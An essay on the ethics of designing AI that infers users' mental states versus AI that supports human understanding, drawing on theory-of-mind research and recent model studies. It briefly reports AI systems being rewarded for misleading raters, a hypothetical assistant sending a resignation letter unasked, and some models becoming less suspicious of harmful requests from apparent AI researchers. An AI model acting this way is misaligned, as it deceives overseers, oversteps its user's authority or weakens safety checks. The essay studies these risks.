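# Should AI emulate human theory of mind or only support human social interaction? The ethics of each option

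## Theory of mind and the two design options

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to oneself and others, and to use them to explain and predict behavior. Someone who sees a colleague patting his pockets at a locked door uses it to infer that he wants to get in and thinks he has his keys. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then in children. AI designers now have a practical interest in it because so much software has to respond to what people mean and want. They can build systems that infer their users' mental states, or systems that help people understand one another. The choice raises ethical questions about influence, reliance and permission.

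### The concept and the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions about behaviour. They treated whether the theory is a good one as a separate question, so an individual can have a theory of mind and still be wrong about many minds.

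Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videos of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the cage or sat behind a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds on the screen, gave her two photographs and left the room to avoid giving her cues. Only one photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They conceded that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events or choosing what she would have done herself, and that this experiment could not rule out either explanation.

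The actor in the videos has no false beliefs, so an observer can predict his next move from the facts alone. A false-belief test rules this out. In the version that Leslie (2000) describes, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who relies on his own knowledge will say the box. Leslie explains that to say the basket, he has to consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her false belief about where it is. Most children can do this from about age four. Language models now answer many questions of this kind correctly, though researchers disagree about what their success shows.

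### How people understand each other

Researchers also disagree about how people attribute mental states to others. According to theory-theory, people reason from general, mostly unspoken knowledge about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a sample law: someone who wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. According to simulation theory, a person doesn't need such laws. She imagines having the other's beliefs and desires, uses her own decision-making process to work out what would follow, and attributes the result to the other. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, cited in the entry, compare this to predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate from aerodynamic theory or can build a model and test it,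 and in simulation one's own mind serves as the model. Simulation theory predicts that people will sometimes mistakenly attribute to others the state they would be in themselves.

Interactive accounts start from the encounter between people. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, object that older theories portray people as working out each other's minds much as they would a scientific problem. They argue that a good deal of understanding arises in the exchange itself. One of their examples is an experiment with a mother and baby on a two-way video link. When the experimenters replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the session, the baby became seriously upset. The mother's face was as expressive as before, but she was no longer responding to him. This is good evidence that responsiveness matters to infants, but it leaves open how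 much of adult understanding works the same way. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, nevertheless hold that no account of individual mental mechanisms can explain all of adult understanding. Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2012), in *The interactive brain hypothesis*, accept that people sometimes stop and reflect on what another person thinks, and deny only that such reflection is always at work.

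The dispute matters for design because "human-like" means something different on each account. A machine could hold general rules about people fairly easily. It is much less clear how it could use itself as a model of someone with a body, a childhood and a family, or what would count as taking part in an encounter with them. Some autism researchers raise the more basic question of whether the standard concept of theory of mind describes human understanding in general or only one style of it.

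### Mara, Jonas and the two kinds of system

Mara has invited her brother Jonas to dinner and has heard nothing back. She thinks he is ignoring her, but he never saw the invitation. She asks an AI for help writing to him.

The situation resembles the story of Sally and the marble, except that Mara's false belief is about another person's mind. She thinks Jonas knows about the dinner and has decided not to answer. The AI also has less information than the child in the test, because the child sees Ann move the marble and the AI has only Mara's mistaken account.

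The emulation option means building AI that infers its user's mental states in a human-like way and itself acts on what it infers. Such a system would use Mara's wording, and perhaps what she had written on other days, to infer that she is hurt, half expects a refusal, and wants reassurance at least as much as a draft. It might then comfort her before offering any text, or write a message that shows less of her hurt than her own version does. Even if Mara had mentioned none of these feelings, they would be part of the system's user model, which is whatever it represents about its user, whether stated or inferred. A capable system might also infer that Mara is treating a guess about Jonas as a fact, and steer her towards a gentler message without explaining why.

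The support option is to build AI to help people understand and deal with each other. Here the system would direct Mara's attention to Jonas, the third party, meaning a person whom the user's request concerns but who is not using the system. It could ask what she knows, such as whether the message went through or whether Jonas is usually slow to reply, and what else might explain his silence. It could then help her write a short note asking whether he had seen the invitation. Mara would interpret the situation herself and get the answer from Jonas.

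Both systems might well produce the sentence "Perhaps he hasn't seen it," but they would differ in how they reached it and in who does the work afterwards. A single system can also fit both definitions, because emulation is defined by what a system does with its user's mind and support by what the system is for. Even the question "Do you know that he saw it?" is most useful to someone who has assumed that he did, and a system that picks its questions well may have to represent that assumption.

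### Two design traditions

Computers had user models long before they could converse well. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that recommended novels as a librarian would. Grundy asked for the reader's name and a few words of self-description, then filled in the rest from stereotypes, meaning clusters of traits that tend to go together. In Rich's sample session, a new user types "John Greene". The first name alone activates the stereotype for men, and the program assigns him a fairly high tolerance for violence and suffering, a liking for suspense and fast plots, and a negative interest in romance. Grundy stored a confidence rating and the reasons for each guess so that it could resolve conflicts when better evidence arrived.

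Rich distinguished user models that people write for themselves from those that a system infers, and chose inference. She argued that asking for everything would take too many questions, and that people are often unable or unwilling to answer accurately. Her program modelled lasting tastes and traits but not what a reader believed at a given moment, so it is more a precursor of the emulation option than an example of it. Kobsa (1993) reported that user modelling, which began in programs that conversed in ordinary language, had spread to tutoring, help systems and information retrieval, among other fields.

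Affective computing added feelings, and Picard, in *Affective Computing for HCI*, describes it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotion". Part of the inspiration was a newspaper article about the inventor Manfred Clynes, who had made a device to measure the pressure of a finger on an immovable button and found characteristic patterns for joy, sadness and anger (Picard, 2010). The field covers more than emulation. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* presents systems through which people could convey emotion to computers and, through computers, to other people. Her group also worked on tools for developing social and emotional skills.

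Researchers also built such systems into social robots and animated characters. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that responded to people's voices and movements with facial expressions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World* describes later work on "virtual peers", animated children who do school tasks with real ones. In one five-week experiment, some children discussed science with a virtual peer that spoke African American Vernacular English and then switched to school English to practise a presentation. Those children used more of the reasoning teachers look for than children whose virtual peer spoke school English throughout. The researchers attributed the gain to the greater rapport the children felt.

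The same essay gives a history of the rival tradition. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which most accounts treat as the birth of AI, was based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The Macy Conferences on Cybernetics, held between 1946 and 1953, had brought together psychiatrists, anthropologists and mathematicians, who discussed speaker and listener as a single unit and asked how people and machines might work together. The essay's author wishes AI had taken its founding story from the Macy Conferences. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the Macy participants also wanted machines to serve as models of human cognition, and the author's own approach to interdependence relies on artificial children that build rapport.

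Work on augmenting human abilities is a plainer source for the support option. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people should set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work that prepares for decisions. Douglas Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962) set out a programme for improving people's ability to deal with complex problems. In a public demonstration in 1968, he worked on a shared screen with a colleague about thirty miles away while they saw each other by video. "The Computer as a Communication Device", published that year by Licklider and Robert Taylor, argued that people communicate by comparing their mental models, and that a computer could display those models for both parties to see and change. This is close to what Mara and Jonas need. But Licklider and Taylor also imagined a personal program, OLIVER,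 that would take notes on what its owner read and bought and would know who the owner's friends were, so the support tradition included a user model almost from the start.

Computer support for groups became a research field in 1984, when Irene Greif and Paul Cashman organised a workshop on what they called computer-supported cooperative work. Researchers in the field studied shared documents, calendars, email and meetings. For the most part, the software transmitted and organised what people said to each other, and people interpreted it themselves.

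### The current discussion

Researchers from both traditions now meet at workshops on theory of mind in AI. *ToMinHAI 2024*, a report by AI-ALOE, an American research institute for AI in adult education, summarises the first meeting of a series that began in 2024. At that meeting, Winnie Street listed what language models with a theory of mind might do. For individuals, they could clarify ambiguous goals, adapt a conversation to the person's inferred state of mind and respond with more empathy. For groups, they could foster cooperation and assist with moral reasoning and joint decisions. Her list covers the aims of both options, but the models she describes would use a theory of mind to help groups as well as individuals.

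A second workshop series, ToM4AI, is part of AAAI, a large AI conference. Its first meeting, in March 2025, drew more than 150 people. The next was held in Singapore in January 2026, and its proceedings, *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), include a paper on SAMI, which Georgia Tech has run for ten semesters in its online master's programme in computer science, with more than 11,000 users. SAMI extracts hobbies, locations and academic interests from students' introductory posts and recommends students to each other. It is plainly meant to support human social interaction, and it depends on user models that it partly infers and sometimes gets wrong. If a student mentions living in Atlanta and being born in Seoul, SAMI may record that the student lives in Seoul and recommend other students on that basis. Users asked for corrections so often that its developers designed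 a way for it to trace the error, fix it and explain the change.

The editors suggest in their introduction to that volume that perhaps "human-like social intelligence should not be the ultimate engineering goal for AI". They argue for this only briefly, in closing, but the doubt is striking because they organised a workshop on giving AI a theory of mind. Hieu Minh Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby et al., 2025) names invasion of privacy, deception and unwarranted emotional attachment as risks to users. At the 2024 workshop, Justin Weisz and colleagues told a fictional story in which an AI's model of its user is so good that the user comes to rely on it completely.

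Both options raise ethical concerns about manipulation, dependence and consent. Manipulation is influencing people by exploiting their weaknesses or hiding how the influence works, instead of giving them reasons. A system could exploit Mara's fear of rejection, or help her manipulate Jonas in a similar way. Dependence is continued reliance on a system that no longer benefits the person or that weakens an ability or relationship they need. This would happen if Mara came to ask the AI what Jonas meant and stopped asking Jonas. Consent concerns whether people have agreed to let a system infer what they think and feel. Mara can at least be asked, but Jonas may not know that the conversation took place.

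## Predicting behaviour, representing mental states and emulating human thought

Whether an AI needs a model of Mara's mind to help her, and whether its designers could leave one out, depends on what they mean by "theory of mind". The term covers three abilities that often occur separately: predicting behaviour from patterns, representing the beliefs and desires that explain it, and reproducing how people infer those beliefs and desires, including their mistakes.

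### Three meanings of "AI with a theory of mind"

A system can predict behaviour without representing any mental state. If its training data included millions of message threads, it may have learned that people who hear nothing back usually write again within a week and keep the second message short. It could then predict fairly well what Mara will do next without needing to represent her belief that Jonas is ignoring her, much as someone can predict rain from a falling barometer without knowing why one follows the other.

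A system that represents mental states has one internal representation of what a person believes and another of what she wants, and it uses both to predict what she will do. To distinguish this from pattern-matching, a tester can change the person's belief and keep the rest of the story familiar. Suppose Sally watches through a window while Ann moves the marble from the basket to the box. Most versions of the story end with Sally looking in the basket, so a system that relies on the usual ending will answer "basket", while one that keeps track of what Sally has seen will answer "box".

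Another test is whether a model can predict people's reasons. In the proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, Zhenze Mo and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses comments from an online forum where people judge each other's conduct. Given someone's earlier comments and a new story, a model has to predict that person's verdict and, separately, the moral principle behind it. Two commenters might both blame a man for reading his partner's diary, one because he invaded her privacy and the other because he lied about it afterwards. They would disagree about a man who read the diary but admitted it at once. A system that had learned only how often each of them blames people could not predict that disagreement.

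Emulating human thought requires more than predicting behaviour or representing mental states. Human theory of mind has known flaws, and a system that emulated it would share them. One is the curse of knowledge, in which a person's own knowledge biases her judgement of what others believe. Adults who know where an object is overestimate the chance that someone with a false belief about its location will look in the right place. A system that tracked the false belief exactly would not make this error, so making it would suggest human-like thinking. Alon and colleagues observe that cognitive scientists treat biases as clues to how the mind works, while engineers treat them as defects to correct. The researchers think engineers should be slower to correct them, because human bias seems to foster trust and saves effort in working out what others will do.

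### Inferring mental states with Bayes' rule

Cognitive scientists often describe the attribution of mental states as inference by Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change the probability of an explanation. "Action Understanding as Inverse Planning" (2009), by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, is the best-known example of this approach. Agents plan by working out which actions will get them what they want. The paper's model reverses this process to infer goals from actions. It assumes that agents act more or less sensibly to get what they want, and calculates which goals would make the observed action likely. Its conclusions about simple animated figures closely matched those of human viewers. Later versions also included the agent's beliefs.

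Mara can apply the same reasoning to her brother. Suppose there are two explanations for his silence. Going by what she knows of him, the probability that he is angry is 0.2 and the probability that he hasn't seen the invitation is 0.8. These are the priors. Then he answers another message of hers warmly and says nothing about dinner. If he were angry, the probability of such a reply would be only 0.1. If he hadn't seen the invitation, it would be 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides by the total:

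P(angry | warm reply) = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.02 ÷ 0.50 = 0.04

The probability that Jonas is angry falls from 20% to 4%, because the reply was six times as likely if he hadn't seen the invitation as if he was angry.

The same reply would reassure a more anxious sister much less. If Mara had started out 90% sure that he was angry, the calculation would give 0.09 ÷ 0.15, and she would still put the probability at 60%. An AI that told her anger was very unlikely could fail to convince her even if its own calculation was correct, unless it had also worked out how sure she had been at first.

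The calculation also covers only the explanations that someone has thought to include. Jonas may have seen the invitation but be too embarrassed to admit that he can't afford the train. That would be a very good explanation for a warm message that doesn't mention dinner, but if it was left out, its starting probability is zero and no evidence can raise it.

A program that works this way represents mental states, but we need not assume that it emulates human thought. People may reach the same conclusions by different means, and few do so by multiplying likelihoods. A designer who wanted the program to show the curse of knowledge would have to build that error in.

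### How language models perform on the tests

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers' views on theory of mind in language models shifted repeatedly. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that large models fell well short of people. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that newer models passed false-belief tests and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the tests. In one, a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model still answered that the person looking at it believed it held chocolate. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Llama 2 with human participants on a range of tests, and found GPT-4 as good as people on false beliefs but worse at recognising a faux pas. All of these models are long out of date, so Ullman's method of altering the tests is now more useful than any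 of the scores.

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, set out requirements for a proper test. It has to contrast what the model can tell from the story with what a character knows, in a way that learned sequences of behaviour can't explain. It also mustn't reward simpler skills, such as noticing the most striking change in a scene. They tested several generations of models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI with questions about what a character knows, what the character feels, and what one character believes about another's mental state. Reading comprehension had improved over the generations, but accuracy still dropped as the questions became harder. The extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved comprehension but tended to lower scores on the harder questions.

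Aoshima and Akiyama add a caution that applies to nearly all of this research. In the tests, a model reads about other people as an outside observer, and success at that doesn't guarantee success with the person it is talking to. A user like Mara may leave out information that a story would have supplied.

Reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, brought large gains in mathematics and programming. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they bring similar gains in theory of mind, comparing nine reasoning and ordinary models from the same families on three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers a broad range of mental states. The ordinary models did better in every comparison on ToMATO, which uses conversations between role-playing agents. Results were mixed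 on HiToM, which nests beliefs up to four deep (such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks). OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest.

Gong and colleagues also removed the multiple-choice options from HiToM. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model, then improved markedly. Their written reasoning suggested that they had done worse with the options because they compared each one with the story instead of working out who believed what.

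The claim that long reasoning itself hurts performance is less secure. Gong and colleagues capped answers where they could at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at that length, so some of them may be answers that were cut off. The nine models also date from 2024 and 2025. The study does show that skill at formal reasoning didn't reliably carry over to reasoning about minds, even within a single family of models.

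### The curse of knowledge in people and in models

High scores can't show whether a model thinks as people do, since people don't score perfectly. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot, in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, therefore tested models for an error that people make. He adapted an experiment that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom had run on adults in 2007. Alice puts her violin in the blue one of four containers and goes out. Her sister moves it to another container and then rearranges all four. The test-taker estimates the percentage chance that Alice will look first in each container. In some versions test-takers learn which container now holds the violin, and in others they learn only that it has moved, but Alice's belief is the same in every version.

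When adults knew where the violin was, their estimate of the chance of a search there was 11 percentage points higher, and another 15 points higher if that container looked like a sensible place to search. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% every time. The older GPT-4o-mini gave it between 12% and 35%, mostly because it answered as if asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o did better when the story named the violin's new location, the reverse of the human pattern. GPT-5 did better than people and the other two models did worse, but none of them made the human error.

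Yongsatianchot then asked the models to predict what human participants would say. GPT-5 predicted that people would give the blue container 80–85%, but the actual figures were 59–71%. It mentioned that participants' own knowledge would affect their answers in about a fifth or less of its reasoning. It therefore had some representation of the bias without having the bias itself. It also cited published findings about such tests in roughly half of its reasoning, so its perfect score may partly reflect familiarity with the literature. Even so, the result separates representing a bias from emulating it about as clearly as one experiment could.

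A second study, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), appears at first to find the human error in models that speak as characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model understands Spanish but its character doesn't, yet when a companion asks what the men said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang gave every scene a twin with a different hidden fact and subtracted the rate at which replies happened to name the twin's fact. Across 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, characters used information from speech in a language they didn't know at a rate 67 percentage points above this baseline, and from speech they couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above it.

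Most of these models could identify what the character could perceive. When asked separately about the language barrier, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. One character even complained that he couldn't understand a word, then brought up the parking lot the speakers had mentioned. Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely made this mistake. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made it much less often at a higher reasoning setting.

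The models' failure has little in common with the human one beyond its name. Birch and Bloom's adults misjudged what someone else would do, whereas Zhang's models usually judged correctly what the character could perceive but then wrote dialogue that ignored it. A system can evidently represent a mental state without acting on it. The failure also depended on details that would hardly matter to a person. For one model, Gemma-4-31B, changing the layout of the scene data raised the figure from 0 to 62 points. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a related gap in models that represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

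If Mara asked an AI to play Jonas so that she could rehearse a phone call, a model with this weakness might have him respond to feelings she had confided only to the AI. Zhang found a fix, which is to give the model only the information the character would have, instead of relying on it to ignore the rest.

### Whether a chatbot can avoid modelling its user

In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) traces a two-year project at Harvard to this exchange. Many Portuguese words for describing a person mark gender, so the chatbot had to guess hers or avoid those words. In English, it could have made the same guess and she might never have noticed.

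Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered whether such a system held an internal model of the user's gender. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from their laboratory, examined Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained these on conversations in which language models had played users of a given age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes identified these attributes with 94–98% accuracy. The researchers trained a second set of probes to change the model's internal state, so that it would respond as if to, say, an older or wealthier user.

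They built these probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner. It shows what the model has inferred about the user and how strongly, beside the chat window, and updates during the conversation. The user can correct an attribute and see how the answers change. In a study with 19 participants, the inferences were right 78% of the time after six turns, well below the figures for role-played users. According to Weaver, seven participants said the dashboard made the system more transparent, and some felt surveilled. Since a user model would exist anyway, one said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

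A later analysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), casts doubt on what the probe scores prove. Garg tested how well counts of short word and letter sequences in the conversations could predict the same attributes without a language model.

| Attribute | Probe on the model's internal state | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

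The probes did no better than the word counts, within the margin of error. The role-players had written each attribute into their lines, so almost any method would detect it. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can't establish that the model has a user model, but adds that they don't show it lacks one. This criticism is fair, but it applies only to the accuracy figures. Word counts can't explain the dashboard's other evidence, which is that altering the model's internal state alters its replies.

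In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a stronger test around such alterations. They took three small open models and about 58,000 texts, nearly half of them real conversations with chatbots, and had each model answer multiple-choice questions about the user in each text. They then compressed the model's internal state at the end of the text into 128 numbers and fed these to a second copy of the model, which received the questions but not the text. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first, so the 128 numbers had to contain whatever the model had inferred about the user.

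Holmov and colleagues could then change the inference. In Llama 3.1, pushing the numbers towards a different value, such as "female" instead of "male", changed the model's answers about the user in 78% of trials, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. The edits also affected ordinary output, including which film the model recommended. They weren't very precise, since answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time. But they are good evidence that these models hold an inference about the user and use it.

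Holmov and colleagues also decoded the average of all the user representations and found a default user in all three models: male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning. Only the last attribute came with high confidence. A model that has learned little about Mara may therefore start from a default user rather unlike her. They also found that probes trained on users who announce their attributes were almost perfect on similar announcements but poor on natural conversations. Studies that plant obvious clues, as the early work on Llama 2 did, may therefore reveal little about what models infer from ordinary conversation.

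The 13 user attributes that Holmov and colleagues examined include age and income, which aren't mental states. Inferring them goes no further than what Rich's Grundy did when it drew inferences from a user's first name. But the attributes also include the user's emotional state, their trust in AI, and whether they want the truth or only confirmation, which are much closer to theory of mind.

Models can also reveal such inferences in plain text, without probes. "Beyond Memorization" (Staab et al., 2023) reported that language models could infer Reddit users' location, income and sex from their ordinary comments, with up to 85% accuracy. "User awareness in frontier models" (Zhong, Raghunathan et al., 2026) reports that models can now identify some individual authors by style alone. Some models also behave differently when the user appears to be a known AI researcher. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance,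 can then be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests.

A chatbot that runs on a language model therefore can't avoid having information about its user, because the user's words contain it. Garg's word counts are better evidence of this than the probes are. Experiments that edit models' internal states also indicate that the models use this information, whether or not anyone has asked them to.

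### What models fail to ask about

Oddly, models that infer so much still give advice as if nothing were missing. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) argues that language models have no representation of the person beyond the text in front of them. The name comes from the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have no access to their lives outside work. Someone who asks whether to take a job may have a sick child or a partner who has just lost work. A model can't use these facts if it lacks them, but Litvak and Liu think the more serious problem is that it doesn't register that such facts might exist.

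The researchers wrote 30 requests for advice from ten fictional people and marked what a good adviser would want to know for each request. They then tested five models under four conditions, with a short summary of the person, with a form they call the Severance Schema, with both and with neither. The form lists six areas of life, such as health, finances and dependants, personal history and feelings, and marks each one "unknown" until the model has information about it. A sixth model graded the answers.

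The summary alone, which resembles a commercial assistant's memory feature, made advice more useful and better fitted to the person. But with it, the models invented personal details in 3.7–11.7% of answers, compared with 1% or fewer without a summary. They also mentioned fewer of the relevant facts they were missing. Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned 2.6 per answer with no information about the person, 2.2 with the summary, and 5.8 with an empty form. Having a few facts seems to have made the models more likely to guess the rest.

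The form also reduced the rate of harmful advice in every model, from 16.3% to 2.0% in DeepSeek V3 but only from 14.3% to 10.3% in Qwen3-235B. In one example, a 67-year-old man in remission from cancer asks for a letter telling his doctor that he will refuse recommended vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 had his medical history in both conditions. It noted the cancer and drafted the letter when given only the summary, but when also given the form, it withheld the letter and asked whether he had talked to his oncologist. Such questions made the initial responses slightly less useful to users. Litvak and Liu tested a second turn only with Claude, and found that this loss disappeared once the person had answered.

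Litvak and Liu's conclusion about what models represent is less secure than their advice about prompts, because they studied the models' answers and didn't look inside the models. Zhang's characters show that a model can represent something correctly and fail to act on it, so a model might represent that it lacks information about a user's health and still not mention it. The people in the experiment were also fictional. Still, the result fits well with the default user that Holmov and colleagues found. A system that fills gaps with an average person has a kind of user model, but no particular reason to ask questions. In Mara's case, an assistant that remembered an old quarrel with Jonas might settle on anger as the explanation and never ask whether the invitation had arrived.

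### What a designer can and cannot choose

A designer who builds on a language model can't prevent it from modelling the user, even if the system is only meant to support human interaction. A system built only to help Mara write to Jonas will still infer from her draft that she is upset, and probably much else. A designer who wants to rule this out has to use simpler software, such as a shared calendar or a form with fixed questions, and give up most of what makes a chatbot helpful.

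Telling a model to disregard what it has inferred is a weak measure. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations that contained demographic cues with matched ones that didn't, in five models, and located an internal signal that tracked the resulting changes in recommendations. Removing the signal often suppressed the cue's influence better than asking the model to ignore demographics, and left general performance largely intact. But whether they could remove one attribute without disturbing the others depended on the model and the attribute. A setting such as "don't take my gender into account" is therefore feasible, but it isn't guaranteed to leave other attributes undisturbed. Forbidding a system to mention its inferences achieves even less than telling it to disregard them because, as Holmov and colleagues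 point out, an inference can go on shaping answers after the model stops stating it, and is then harder to inspect.

Designers have much more control over what happens around the model. They decide whether it keeps notes on Mara between conversations, whether she can see and correct what it has inferred, and whether it must list the information it lacks. They also decide which information reaches it, which is how Zhang stopped the leaks. Above all, they can decide what an inference is used for, such as softening Mara's message without telling her or choosing a question to ask her. Both uses raise the separate question of whether she has agreed to the inference.

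Designers can build a system that has a warm manner and infers fairly well what people believe, but no experiment described here produced a model that reasons about minds as people do, making the same errors for the same reasons. GPT-5's perfect score on the violin test suggests that better models may be reasoning less like people. A designer who chooses emulation today therefore gets a system that responds in a human style but infers mental states differently from people.

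## The argument for giving AI a human-like theory of mind

Current models already infer a good deal about their users, though not in the way people do. Anyone arguing for emulation therefore has to explain both why designers should improve this ability and why they should make it more humanlike.

Matta (2024), in *AI and Theory of Mind*, sets out such a case as premises and a conclusion. Human-like interaction requires an understanding of other people's mental states. AI systems have too little of this understanding and do better when designers add it, and progress in machine learning has made adding it feasible. AI should therefore emulate aspects of theory of mind. The form is useful, but the opening premise assumes that interaction with AI ought to be human-like, which is much of what needs proving. Mara wants help with a message to her brother, and she may not care whether the helper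 resembles a person. A stronger argument begins with help:

1. Helping someone well requires knowing what they believe, want and feel.
2. A system with a better theory of mind gives better help.
3. The system's theory of mind should resemble the human one.

Someone who accepts only the first two has a reason to build AI that models its users accurately, by whatever method works. The argument can easily stop supporting human-likeness, as it does in Matta's own essay, where Matta also argues that AI can keep its data-driven methods and treat users' mental states as one more kind of data to learn from. A system built that way would represent mental states without reasoning about them as people do.

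### Why a helper needs to know what someone wants

People often ask for something other than what they need. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who types "Help me file my tax return". The user might want a tax adviser, help with filling in the form, or an explanation of how filing works. A model that can infer which one the user wants will give a more useful answer. Street adds that because this inference is specific to the user, it could offset a weakness of the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is that it generalises from the ratings of thousands of people.

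Computer scientists have a formal model of this problem, called an assistance game. Alan Fern and colleagues described an early version in 2014. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed another in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In an assistance game a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set it out, both players try to maximise

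J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · R(s, a_person, a_machine; θ) ]

Here, s is the situation at step t, the two a's are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ is the person's goal. R is the reward for those actions given that goal, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is an expected value because the machine can't observe θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act.

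Suppose Mara wants her message either to make up with Jonas (probability 0.6) or to get him to explain himself (probability 0.4). A message that suits her goal is worth 10 to her, and one that suits the other goal is worth −10. The assistant can write the likelier message at once, or it can first ask her which she wants, which subtracts 1 for the trouble.

Guess: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Ask: 10 − 1 = 9

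Asking is much better, and it stays better as long as the question's burden on her is less than 8. The assistant might also learn from watching Mara edit. Suppose she deletes the line "Why didn't you answer me?" from a draft, and that she would do so with probability 0.7 if she wanted to make up and 0.1 if she wanted an explanation. The probability that she wants to make up rises to 0.42 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.91, and a guess is now worth about 8.3, still less than the 9 from asking. With these values, the assistant should guess only when it is more than 95% sure.

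The threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do. Street imagines a system that takes a user's complaints about their boss as a wish to resign and sends the resignation letter. If a wrong message were worth −50 instead of −10, the assistant would have to be over 98% sure before acting without asking.

Mara might answer inaccurately, and Rich had Grundy rely on inference partly because of this risk. But if Mara's answer were right only 80% of the time and the assistant followed it, asking would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is still more than an immediate guess. Asking is worse than guessing only if her answers are right less than 65% of the time.

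These calculations explain why advocates of assistance games prefer them to learning from ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can mistake an unhelpful answer for a helpful one, so a system can be rewarded for misleading them. Training on ratings of single answers also discourages clarifying questions, since a question looks less helpful than an answer. In an assistance game the reward depends on whether the person's goal is met, so a machine that doesn't know the goal has a reason to find out.

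The games also show why knowing about goals isn't enough. An action is evidence of a goal only to someone who knows how people with that goal behave. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), how a machine should update its beliefs depends on the person's whole strategy as well as the action it has just seen. Mara's deleted line means something different if she edits carefully than if she deletes whatever embarrasses her. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) warns that the exact solutions of assistance games may assume more rational behaviour than people show. A machine that expected Mara to choose each word for its effect would read too much into a careless one. To interpret what she does, it needs some account of what she believes and how she feels, and this is the best support for the premise that a helper must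 know about beliefs and feelings as well as goals.

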